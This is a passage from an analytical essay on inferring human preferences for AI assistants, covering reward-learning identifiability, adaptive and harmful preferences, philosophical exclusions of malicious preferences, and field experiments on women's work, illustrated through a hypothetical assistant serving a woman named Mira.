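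D measures how well the model predicts the person's behaviour given what she really wants, so nobody can calculate it without already knowing what she wants. The result gives researchers a good reason to improve their choice models, but no way to check how accurate the model in Mira's assistant already is.

### Acting while several explanations remain

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that several reward functions will often fit the evidence, and ask what a system can still do. They call the reward functions that fit all the evidence the *feasible set*, which can shrink as evidence is added. Suppose the assistant has only a range for Mira's β, from 0.5 to 2. Her refusals then imply that the value of the course is between −4.4 and −1.1. If she says truthfully that she would take it for a payment worth 2 units to her,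 its value can't be below −2, so the range narrows to between −2 and −1.1.

Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice that does best in the worst remaining case. If the task is to estimate the value of the course, that choice is the midpoint, −1.55, which can't be wrong by more than 0.45. If the task is to decide whether to accept, the ambiguity doesn't matter, since every value in the range is negative. This approach is useful for Mira's assistant, which may not need to know exactly what she wants. It helps less with the mirror image, where only −2.2 and +2.2 remain and the safest estimate is 0, which is certainly wrong. The method also can't supply a choice model, because the kinds of evidence that Lazzati and Metelli list already depend on one.

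Predicting what someone would do is harder in conditions that the observer has never seen her face. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied this problem for AI systems under the generous assumptions that the system chooses optimally, knows what its actions lead to in familiar conditions, and has a goal that the observer can measure. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the result also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI would choose for patients on a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one level.

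Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that match everything the observer has seen. In one, the first treatment works for 20 percent of these patients and the second for 80 percent. In the other, the first works for 80 percent and the second for 40 percent. The observer can't tell which model the AI uses, so the observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. This is generally easier if the new conditions were already common in the data.

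People are rarely as competent as this imaginary AI, so predicting their behavior should be at least as hard. If Mira has seldom seen anyone like her finish a course, the assistant can tell little from her record about what she would do in a town where many people like her had finished one.

### Other evidence and what it assumes

Psychologists have catalogued many human errors, and Chan and colleagues found that even a rough idea of which kind a person makes can help infer what the person wants. The methods that infer beliefs and wants together depend on the same knowledge. But psychologists can't call a choice an error without a standard of correct choice, and people sometimes disagree about the standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which participants disagreed about what was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices. Some changed their minds when the researchers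 argued for one of the answers. Psychologists can therefore say a good deal about whether Mira is misjudging her chance of passing, but less about whether her contentment is an error.

Tan and colleagues suggest starting from limits on people's time and attention. This approach, called *resource rationality*, treats many apparent errors as sensible shortcuts. It makes the mirror image unlikely, because Mira would have to work out which option was better and then avoid it. It also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought, so a refusal Mira made while clearing forty messages would count for less than one she had considered overnight.

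Inferring errors in this way depends on the assumption that people use their limited time to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about slow programs shows that preferring explanations that need little computing would not be enough. They also say that such inference is extremely difficult in practice, and they object to versions that treat people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The basic assumption still seems one of the most reasonable available.

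The assistant can also ask Mira. Researchers have extended the Boltzmann model to cover what people say as well as what they do. Remarks are still behaviour, so the proof applies to them. A mirror-image Mira would say the opposite of what she meant. The assistant can usually assume that people mean what they say, but this is less safe if Mira thinks her employer can read her answers. Even sincere answers can change, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people judge their own values. A sincere "I don't want it" could come from contentment or resignation.

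Seeing Mira choose in varied circumstances helps as the cash payment did. If she declines evening courses but accepts a daytime one, the evenings are probably the problem. This inference assumes that she makes decisions in much the same way at both times of day. Variety narrows the explanations only when combined with such an assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do in every circumstance and still cannot tell which explanation is right.

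Looking inside a person might help identify her preferences when her behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, an opponent who has been playing with great confidence. She may want money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even stronger. If she were a computer program, someone who knew what each variable stood for could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a real person, they would have to know what her brain states stood for.

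Language models are a more practical source of assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge which of one another's choices are mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond what they have observed. People write down many of these judgements, and language models learn from that writing. Tan and colleagues point to evidence that the models often use evaluative words correctly, though in 2024 they thought that language models alone would represent human decisions poorly. They proposed building what language models have learned into a more structured model of how people decide.

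A language model could probably recognise that Mira is mistaken if she turns down a free course because she thinks there is a fee. It would be less reliable on whether someone is wrong to be content with little, because common opinion about that can be badly wrong, as it was among the emergency workers who imagined life with a spinal injury.

### A preference does not carry its history

Suppose the assistant has overcome all of these difficulties. It knows that the course really is worth −2.2 to Mira, and that she is not procrastinating or misinformed. It still doesn't know whether her preference is adaptive. She might have a neighbour with exactly the same wants and the same way of choosing, who took two courses in her twenties and found them dull, while Mira grew up with no courses to take. They would now respond identically to every offer. If U stands for a woman's present wants, p for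 how she chooses, and H for her history, and if history affects her present choices only through U and p, then

P(H | choices, U, p) = P(H | U, p)

Once U and p are known, further choices give the assistant no information about H. It could guess H from how often women with these preferences have had few openings, but then it would treat Mira and her neighbour alike.

The assistant therefore needs evidence about which options she has had, and even her present options are easy to get wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* studies systems that are mistaken about which options a person could choose from, and Skalse and Abate report its finding that such mistakes can be catastrophic. Suppose Mira is offered 100 courses and declines 90, but 80 of those she declined clash with her shifts. She had a real choice only 20 times, and accepted 10 of those offers. With β = 1, the course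 is then worth as much to her as declining, and the estimate of −2.2 came entirely from counting courses that she couldn't attend. Her past options are harder to establish, because a log of messages doesn't show the courses that nobody offered her.

Changes in people's options provide another kind of evidence. If a college opens nearby and Mira gradually starts accepting while her neighbour does not, this suggests her old preference depended on the lack of openings. Field experiments can test for this kind of effect in many people at once. But Mira may instead have learned that people like her pass, which would mean her earlier refusals were misinformed. If she kept declining, she might be content, or two years of openings might be too few to undo the effect of twenty years without them.

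Most methods for predicting choices assume that this kind of change won't happen. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The study's economists inferred people's preferences under the high tax and used them to predict the effects of other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. The method assumes that people's preferences would stay the same if the taxes changed. That may be reasonable for cars, but for Mira it means assuming that her preferences have not adapted.

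Even a complete record of someone's choices doesn't show by itself whether an influence changed their preferences or their judgement. Suppose Mira accepted nine in ten of the courses she was offered until her employer began disparaging them, and has declined nine in ten since. His remarks may have changed what she wants, in which case she has acted on her preferences throughout. Or she may still want the courses, and his remarks have overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both kinds of explanation can fit everything a person does before and after an influence.

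They suggest that an influence overrides someone's wants if it leads her to act in ways that are very bad for her by the standard of those wants. But the definition only works once someone has chosen which wants to use, and they admit it has no natural starting point, since failing to make a person perfectly rational would also count as overriding her. Most people would use the wants Mira had before the remarks. But if her hopes have always been low, the assistant would have to compare her with someone she might have become.

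## Whether rational or endorsed preferences can still be harmful

Suppose the assistant could identify and discard the preferences that rest on false beliefs and those their owners would disown after careful thought, and then serve the rest. If Mira's refusal remained, it would probably do little harm, since at worst she would miss out on better pay. Her employer's wish to keep her unqualified might also remain, which is more worrying.

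### A tyrant who makes no mistakes

Hume held that reason can correct only beliefs and choices of means. He therefore wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or knowingly to prefer a smaller good for oneself to a larger one. He thought sympathy or benevolence prompts people to act morally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) explains, and he was not defending cruelty. On this account, giving more information to someone who lacks sympathy would not make him kinder.

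Gabriel argues that if people can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, then aligning an AI system with their informed preferences does little to exclude preferences for harming themselves or others. He thinks designers may still have to limit what such a system can do.

The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), which imagines an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs and knows exactly how much his victims suffer. His aims don't conflict, and on reflection he wants to be like this. A system that served his informed and endorsed preferences would help him make people suffer.

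Sharon Street accepted much of this in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they value, so a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture. She argues that this sounds absurd mainly because readers picture an ordinary cruel man, who also wants affection, fears disgrace and loves somebody, so his cruelty conflicts with other things he values. The coherent Caligula has none of these attachments and is closer to an alien than to any historical tyrant. Everyone else would still have excellent reasons to lock him up. Her answer makes the example easier to accept as a claim about reasons, but it doesn't help a designer whose system is supposed to serve whoever uses it.

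Caligula's case shows only that consistency and true beliefs don't by themselves rule out cruelty. Since nobody is quite like him, it can't show how cruel real people would remain after reflection.

### Desires learned under oppression

People can also have harmful preferences about their own lives that better information would not change. Superson (2005) argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* that this is true of many desires deformed by oppression, such as a woman's desire to be servile. The usual tests for informed desires require full information and the absence of psychosis, and Hill's deferential wife could meet both requirements. She could know what other wives do, what she would earn on her own and what a divorce would cost, and still be glad to put her husband first.

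Information would help in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three usual features of deformed desires: they form in response to unjust conditions, satisfying them mostly benefits the people in power, and they typically involve deception about what the person wants or what is good for her. A wife who defers to her husband because she thinks women can't manage money might change her mind after keeping the accounts for a year. Superson's argument concerns women whose deference doesn't depend on a mistaken belief like this.

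Requiring reflection doesn't reliably identify those cases either. Andrea Westlund proposed a demanding version of reflective endorsement, in which a person must be ready to answer critics with reasons for what she wants. The deferential wife fails this test because she can't give good reasons for ranking her husband's wishes above her own. But a committed anti-feminist passes if she takes the challenge seriously and answers it, for instance by citing the Bible. Both women defer to their husbands to the same extent, so if deference itself harms them, the test misses the harm to the woman who can defend her preference.

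Superson proposes an addition inspired by Kant, arguing that the features of deformed desires make them irrational for anyone who appreciates her own equal worth. This would exclude servility even if the woman can defend it. But a person could know every fact about wages, marriage and law without accepting that she has equal worth, so the addition puts a moral judgement into the definition of rationality. Superson is open about this judgement, and most readers share it, but a designer who adopted her test could no longer claim to be correcting only mistakes of fact.

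Harriet Baber doubts that the problem is as common as these arguments suggest. Nussbaum describes an Indian woman, Jayamma, who put up with badly paid work because she thought it was her lot. Baber replies that Jayamma had settled for second best and would have taken a raise if offered one. She thinks that women who stay with violent husbands often prefer a package that includes a home and food, without preferring the violence itself. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) uses such points to defend preference utilitarianism, the kind that Elster criticised, and argues that its critics misunderstand what a preference is.

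If Baber is right about these women, a system that served their preferences would look for a better package, which is what their critics want for them too. She treats how many women are like this as an empirical question. Her reply leaves open what to do about a woman who would turn down the better package.

### Whether reason also judges ends

Hume's opponents deny that the coherent Caligula is fully rational. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that the way he chooses commits him to respecting other people. When Caligula acts, he treats his ends as worth pursuing because he has chosen them. He must therefore regard his capacity to choose as a source of value. His victims have the same capacity, so he can't consistently treat theirs as worthless.

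The last step of the Kantian argument is the weakest. Gibbard's article on Korsgaard's lectures uses Caligula to challenge this step in particular. Caligula can say that his capacity to choose matters to him because it is his, just as a man can love his own children without having to love everyone's. If the argument worked, a system could derive protection for Mira from her employer's own reasoning. But philosophers have disagreed about it for more than two centuries, so it is a poor basis for protecting her.

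In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He makes no factual error, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much when it arrives. He still seems irrational, and if he is, then an end can itself be irrational. As Farnam Street summarises the argument, a person has reason to avoid future agony whether or not he now cares about it, and people also have reasons, though not always conclusive ones, to prevent the agony of others.

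The Tuesday example is persuasive, but the man in it neglects his own pain. Someone could accept that he is irrational and still think that Caligula is wicked without being irrational. Street also questioned how anyone would know which ends are right. If there are truths about value that don't depend on what anyone values, people who assume that their values match those truths are like someone who assumes he holds the winning lottery ticket. One answer is that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, and nothing comparable gives cruelty the same chance as kindness of being good. This seems right, although someone not already confident that kindness is better would have no reason to accept it.

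Gabriel gives the example of a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, at the expense of his health and relationships. Kant, Parfit and Sen all hold, in various forms, that rationality requires valid ends, so they could call his project irrational. But philosophers who share this view disagree about which ends are valid. Joseph Raz allows a wide variety, while for Kant and Michael Smith the rational ends largely coincide with the moral law. On Kant and Smith's view, keeping only rational preferences removes the harmful ones by definition, but the system's designer has to settle what morality requires before the system can identify a rational preference.

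### Whether reflection makes people agree

Parfit hoped that people who knew the facts, reasoned well and were free of distorting influences would come to largely similar views about what matters. Smith's account of reasons includes a related claim. If they are right, a cruel person would usually come to reject cruelty under these conditions, and designers wouldn't have to choose between moral theories. Coherent extrapolated volition also depends on some such agreement.

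*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports one of the most encouraging experiments on deliberation, in which James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. The participants read balanced briefings, talked in small mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts. Before the weekend, 79 percent of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Afterwards, 40 percent did. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive programmes they had favoured. A comparison group that stayed at home changed much less.

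People who deliberate with others like themselves can come away with more extreme views. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled 63 people in ten groups in two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In private answers afterwards, people were on average more liberal than before in the liberal city and more conservative in the conservative one. Members of the same group agreed with one another more, and the gap between the cities widened.

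The Colorado study is small, and its groups had neither the briefings nor the experts that Fishkin's had, so the difference in results may not come only from who took part. Even so, it shows that discussion can bring a group's members closer together while moving them further from people outside the group. If Mira's employer discussed his wish with other employers who feared losing staff, their agreement would be weak evidence that the wish was harmless.

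How people talk also matters. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report three field experiments in which canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations based on arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations in which the canvasser and the voter also exchanged personal stories without judging each other reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. An effect of that size would leave most people's views almost unchanged. The result fits Hume's account fairly well, because listening to someone's story works partly through sympathy.

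Philosophers reflect on morality professionally and haven't converged on a theory. In the survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, 32 percent favoured deontology, which puts duties first, 31 percent consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37 percent virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Parfit could reply that none of them has reflected under ideal conditions, and that nearly all of them condemn torture for fun whichever theory they prefer. The second point is stronger, because a system that has to exclude sadism only needs people to agree that it is wrong, not why. But this point doesn't extend to servility or to the ranking of work and family, because thoughtful people disagree about those.

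None of these studies tests what people would think after ideal reflection, and it is unclear what experiment could. According to a review of Gibbard's later book *Reconciling Our Aims* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that deciding which conditions are ideal is part of planning how to live, so observation can't settle it. Someone who regards sympathy as a distortion would design a different experiment from someone who regards it as insight, and they might get different answers about cruelty.

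### How much cruelty rests on false belief

A supporter of informed preferences can concede that an informed Caligula could still want to be cruel, but reply that such cases matter little in practice. People who harm others often believe that their victims are dangerous, guilty, or unable to suffer as they themselves do. If most cruelty depends on mistaken beliefs like these, correcting them would prevent most of it, and a designer could rely on the police to deal with the rest.

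*Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence* (Mernyk et al., 2022) found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other side's support for political violence by between 245 and 442 percent. When participants were told the true figures, their own support for violence fell by 34 percent, and a further study found that some of the effect remained about a month later. They seem to have supported violence partly because they expected to need it. However, few had supported it strongly to begin with, and the study measured survey answers, so it can't show that a correction would stop anyone from attacking an opponent.

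Other corrections change beliefs without changing attitudes. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, 2019) describes survey experiments in which Americans were told how many immigrants the country had. Many had greatly overestimated the number, but learning the right one did little to change their views of immigration. The exaggerated figure may have been more a result of their hostility than a cause of it. Similarly, Mira's employer might say the course is worthless because he doesn't want her to take it, in which case he would still object after seeing the pass rates.

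Some people also harm others without holding any false belief. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh had pairs of people decide whether to destroy some of each other's money. Nobody gained by doing so. When the victim could not tell whether the other player or chance had destroyed the money, people destroyed some in almost 40 percent of decisions. The sums were small, and players may have acted out of boredom or curiosity about a strange game, but they understood that they were destroying another person's money.

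Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus looked for sadism more directly in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). They gave 71 people a choice of unpleasant jobs, and about 27 percent chose to drop live insects into a grinding machine when they could have cleaned toilets instead. The machine was fake, and no insects died. Those who chose the grinder scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty. In a second experiment, people with high scores were willing to do a tedious task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. Killing insects is much less serious than torturing people, but a mistake of fact is an unlikely explanation for the second result, since the participants knew that their opponent had done nothing to them.

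In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Alan Fiske and Tage Rai suggest a different reason to doubt that better information would be enough. They argue that most people who commit violence think it is morally right, or even required, as when a father beats a disobedient son. If so, pure sadism is a small part of the problem, as the reply assumed. But the father's main belief is that disobedient sons deserve beatings, and Hume's followers and Parfit's disagree about whether that counts as a false belief. A system that corrected only ordinary factual errors could tell him what beatings do to children, but it would have nothing to correct if he already knew that and still thought his son deserved it.

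### Separate exclusions for preferences about other people

Most economists and philosophers who base morality on preferences exclude malicious preferences separately, rather than trusting information and reflection to remove them. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference utilitarianism, is the clearest example. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he counted only a person's "true" preferences, those the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind for choosing. He then added a second condition to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which would have been unnecessary if the first condition already removed them.

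Russell's approach is similar. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, lists people's nastiness among the complications that a beneficial machine must handle, and proposes to "zero out" preferences that amount to negative altruism, naming sadism and pride or envy. In *Human Compatible* he gives the arithmetic. Let w₁ be how well one person's own life is going and w₂ how well another person's is going. The first person's utility is then

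U₁ = w₁ + C · w₂

where C says how much he cares about the other. It is positive if he wishes her well, zero if he is indifferent and negative if he gains from her losses. Zeroing out means that the machine sets any negative C to 0 before it adds people's utilities together.

Suppose that Mira has come to want the course and now values it at 0.8 units. Her employer would lose nothing if she took it, except that he resents her. His C is −2, so he loses 1.6 units when she gains 0.8. The total is −0.8, and a machine that maximised the sum would keep her out. If his C were 0, the total would be +0.8 and she would get her place.

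Now suppose he bears her no ill will but would lose 1.6 units because he would have to replace her. He objects as strongly as before, but there is no negative C to remove, so the total stays at −0.8. The exclusion therefore protects her from spite but not from self-interest, even when it is ruthless. A machine with only his objections as data couldn't distinguish the two motives, and if he were spiteful, he would have every reason to say he objected because he would have to replace her.

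Envy is harder to exclude than sadism, because much of what people want is relative. A runner wants to win, which requires the others to lose, and someone may want a large house mainly because her neighbours' houses are smaller. Russell lists both relative preferences and the preferences of evil people as open problems for a machine that serves many people. A machine that ignored all relative preferences would miss much of what people care about, but if it counted them all, it might obstruct a neighbour's house extension to preserve someone else's advantage.

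Ronald Dworkin worried about a wider class. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished *personal* preferences, about what a person gets or does herself, from *external* preferences, about what other people get or do. Suppose ten neighbours sincerely think that women shouldn't be out in the evenings, and each would pay 0.1 units to keep Mira at home. Their combined 1 unit outweighs her 0.8. None of them wishes her any harm, so Harsanyi's condition wouldn't exclude their preferences. Dworkin objected that what she can have would then depend on what others think of how she lives. He also called counting external preferences a form of double counting, since some people's preferences would count once in their own affairs and again in hers.

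H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody is counted twice. Each neighbour has a preference about Mira's evenings, and the sum includes it once, as it does hers. Leaving it out would be undercounting. Hart seems right about the counting, but Dworkin's first objection doesn't depend on it. Mira's claim to spend her evenings as she likes shouldn't vary with the number of people who disapprove.

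Excluding every external preference means excluding kind ones too. If Mira's mother badly wants her to have a better life, Dworkin's rule would ignore that wish along with the neighbours' disapproval. Harsanyi eventually accepted this consequence and excluded both kind and hostile preferences. Personal and external preferences also come mixed together. A man may prefer a workplace without women because he likes the atmosphere, which sounds personal, but he likes it because of what he thinks women should be doing. Dworkin didn't expect voters or officials to separate the two reliably, and he thought this was one reason for having rights, which, as Gabriel puts it, work as "trumps" against claims about general utility.

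Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) compares these two kinds of protection. A right limits the results of a decision, whatever preferences went into it, while laundering removes objectionable preferences before anyone adds them up. The difference matters when no right is at stake. Suppose a town must choose between two sites for a bus stop, and one would suit Mira's evening class. A right to education probably doesn't extend to bus stops, so that right wouldn't prevent the neighbours' disapproval from deciding the site. Laundering would exclude their disapproval and leave the choice to people who want to catch a bus.

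### Whether the exclusions need an outside standard

A preference theory may need to exclude sadistic preferences even if victims usually care more about being hurt than sadists care about hurting them, because enough sadists can outweigh a victim. If 10,000 spectators each gain 0.01 units from watching a man suffer, their total gain of 100 units exceeds his loss of 50. With more spectators, the same calculation would justify hurting him more.

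Another possibility is to derive the exclusion from preferences about preferences. Many people who feel envy wish they didn't, and might gladly let a machine ignore it. Most would also give up satisfying their own spite in exchange for protection from everyone else's. Goodin thought laundering could respect people for such reasons, since they have preferences besides the ones they act on. This would justify much of what Harsanyi and Russell want without appealing to outside morality. But it wouldn't protect against someone who is proud of his malice and powerful enough not to need the bargain.

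Harsanyi argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He said that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality has no claim to a hearing. This is the best of the arguments, because anyone who adds up everyone's preferences already assumes that everyone matters. But that assumption is a moral premise. Inverse reinforcement learning could not have inferred it from Caligula's behaviour, and a system built to serve a single customer doesn't rely on it. Designers of such a system would have to add other people's interests as a separate requirement.

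One can also keep a pure preference theory of what is good *for a person* and get the rest of morality elsewhere. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he actually wants. He argues that ill-informed, base and artificially aroused desires, among others, are either not really defective or defective in a way that the theory can allow for. For instance, someone who drinks from a polluted river gets the drink he wanted, but the resulting illness frustrates many of his other desires. On this approach one can admit that cruelty might benefit the cruel and still forbid it. Russell's zero weight would then mean only that any enjoyment the employer gets from his spite gives nobody a reason to hold Mira back.

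None of these exclusions covers servility. The deferential wife wishes nobody ill, so her C for her husband is positive, perhaps very large. Dworkin's rule might remove her wish that he be happy, since that is about someone else, but it would leave her wish to spend her own days serving him. Gabriel suggests that aligning AI with a community's moral beliefs would often keep it from serving malicious goals. That is plausible because most communities condemn malice, but her community may have taught her to be servile.

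### Four harmful preferences and four tests

The table applies four tests to the dehydrated traveller who wants milk, a smoker, the coherent Caligula and the deferential wife.

| Preference | Informed | Reflectively endorsed | Properly formed | Compatible with well-being and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm through misinformation: the traveller wants milk, which will make him worse | Fails, because he would want clear fluids if he knew he was dehydrated | Fails if he learns the facts while reflecting, and may pass if he does not | Usually passes, because an honest mistake involves no manipulation | Fails, because the milk harms him |
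| Addiction: the smoker wants another cigarette | Can pass, because he may know the risks and still want it | Fails if he wishes he could quit, and passes if he is glad to smoke | Doubtful, because nicotine produces the craving whatever he thinks of it, though he may have started freely | Fails on well-being if it ruins his health, though he may have a right to smoke |
| Sadism: Caligula wants others to suffer | Passes, because he makes no factual mistake | Passes, because he approves of his cruelty | Can pass, because nobody need have deceived or manipulated him | Fails, because it violates his victims' rights |
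| Servility learned under oppression: the wife puts her husband first | Can pass, because she may know all her options | Passes if she stands by it, but fails Westlund's version if she cannot answer critics | Disputed, because it fails if the influence had to stay hidden and may pass if her parents taught her openly | Fails if it costs her basic flourishing or if equal standing is part of the standard |

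The last column contains the most failures partly because all four examples involve harm, and only that column's test checks for it directly. People also disagree most about the details of this test. A man who thinks a pleasant habit is worth losing five years of life may reject the entry for smoking, and a well-fed and respected wife might pass the test under Khader's account of basic flourishing.

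Sadism fails only in the last column, so the views that correct mistakes or rely on reflection can't exclude it on their own. These views do better with the traveller and the reluctant smoker. They also have the advantage that both men would probably agree with the verdict, whereas Caligula never would and the deferential wife might not.

Requiring preferences to pass all four tests would remove most of the harmful ones, but also many harmless ones. Someone may love her home town partly because she has wrong ideas about everywhere else, or buy the tea her mother bought, which her mother chose because of an advertisement neither of them remembers. Those preferences would fail a strict test of information or history, but no one would be better off if a machine stopped counting them.

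## When a system may act against a preference it distrusts

An assistant that distrusts Mira's refusal has options besides obeying it forever or enrolling her anyway. It can give her information, look for a better option, ask again later, or decline to help her close off the offer. Field experiments on women's work in Saudi Arabia and India give some idea of how much people's choices change when their information or prospects change.

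### Experiments with information and prospects

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and on average each knew half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But 72 percent underestimated how many men in their own group had agreed, and the average guess was 63 percent.

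A random half of the men then saw the real figures. Every man could either take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who saw the figures, 32.0 percent chose the service, compared with 23.5 percent of those who did not. Three to five months later, 16.2 percent of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8 percent of the others. Employment outside the home was 9.4 percent among the informed men's wives and 7.4 percent among the other wives, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

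In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home for a day and interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. Only 18 percent of the women chose the malls. Among women who first heard that 82 percent of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home, the share was 15 percentage points higher.

For some Saudi wives, a false belief about other people's opinions was a large part of the reason they didn't work outside the home. An observer who saw only how few did so might have concluded that their husbands opposed it, or that the women had adapted to staying in. But about two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card, and about two thirds of the informed women still chose to work from home. These women may have been content, had children to look after, or learned to want less, and the experiments can't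 distinguish these explanations. The first experiment also measured husbands' choices, which are weak evidence of what their wives wanted.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found much the same underestimation among students at King Saud University. The students' answers followed a markedly different pattern on questions about how women's work affects the family, so a correction about women's work in general may not change other worries.

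A change in people's surroundings gives more useful evidence of adaptation than a statistic does. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used an Indian law that reserves some village council leaderships for women. Officials in West Bengal chose the villages at random. The researchers collected 8,453 surveys from parents and from children aged 11 to 15 in 495 villages, and measured the gap between aspirations for boys and for girls. Where a woman had led the council for two election cycles, the gap among adolescents was 32 percent smaller than in villages that had never had the quota. Among parents it was 20 percent smaller in the published article and 25 percent smaller in the abstract on Harvard's website. Girls in those villages had also caught up with boys in schooling and spent less time on housework.

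The researchers found no change in young women's job opportunities, so they mainly credit the example the leaders set. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that low aspirations can depend on surroundings and rise when those change. But it doesn't isolate adaptation, because seeing a woman run the council may also have corrected false beliefs about what women can do. And because children of 11 to 15 are still forming their hopes, the study doesn't show whether a woman who lowered hers twenty years ago would raise them again.

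Attempts to change people's preferences sometimes fail. *Changing Family Attitudes to Promote Female Employment* (Dean and Jayachandran, 2019) tested two ways to make relatives in rural India more supportive of young women's jobs. The women taught for a kindergarten chain in Karnataka. One intervention showed relatives video testimonials, which the trial's registration, *Improving Retention of Female Employees in India By Engaging Family Members* (2019), describes as explaining that work had raised women's self-esteem without bringing stigma or danger. The other prompted a conversation between the teacher and her family about the benefits and difficulties of her job. Neither had any detectable effect on employment or attitudes.

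The study is too small to show deep adaptation that information couldn't change. J-PAL's *The Impact of Light-touch Employer-led Interventions on Attitudes Around Women's Work* lists 171 teachers, 171 male relatives and 124 female relatives, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The women already had the job, so the sample probably left out the most hostile families. The relatives may have had few false beliefs to correct, or may not have trusted a film from the employer.

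A longer programme, two years of classroom discussion about gender equality in India, did change attitudes. Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, found that attitudes became more egalitarian by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to converting 16 percent of regressive attitudes, and that the effect persisted two years after the lessons stopped. The girls' own aspirations did not rise, because they were already high, as Fiala, Fleisje and Reiremo note in *Replication*. It would therefore have been wrong to assume that girls in this setting wanted little.

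### What telling Mira is worth

Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.4 probability that Mira is refusing because of the imagined fee. As in the earlier example, the free course is worth 0.8 units more to her than declining if that is her reason, and 2.2 units less if it is not.

| What the assistant does | Expected value to Mira |
|---|---|
| Enrols her | 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 2.2 = −1.0 |
| Leaves her alone | 0 |
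| Tells her the facts and lets her choose | Up to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

The last figure is a maximum, because it assumes that she reads the message, believes it and always does what is better for her. Telling her is worth about +0.09 at the Boltzmann model's earlier acceptance rates, which were 69 percent if she was misinformed and 10 percent if she wasn't. Leaving her alone is then worth about −0.10, since she accepts a tenth of offers whatever her reason, so telling her still adds about 0.19.

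Enrolling her would beat leaving her alone only if the chance of the fee story were above 0.73. It could never beat a conversation that worked perfectly and cost nothing, since the conversation brings her the same gain if she is misinformed and spares her the loss if she isn't. Real conversations take time and can annoy people. If p is the chance that she is misinformed and c is the cost of asking, enrolling her without a word comes out ahead only when

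2.2 × (1 − p) < c

When c is 0.1, p must be above about 0.95. By the same reasoning, Russell expects an uncertain machine to defer to people.

This works because Mira can settle the question once she knows the price, but she can't settle it if her aspirations have adapted. If the remaining 0.6 is split evenly, there is a 0.3 chance that she is content and a 0.3 chance that she has learned to want little. In both cases she already knows the course is free and values it at −2.2, so she refuses nine times in ten even after the assistant tells her the price. If she does refuse, the chance that she was mistaken about the fee drops from 0.4 to about 0.19, and the other two chances each rise to about 0.41. Because those two rise equally, her refusal doesn't help the assistant tell whether she is content or resigned.

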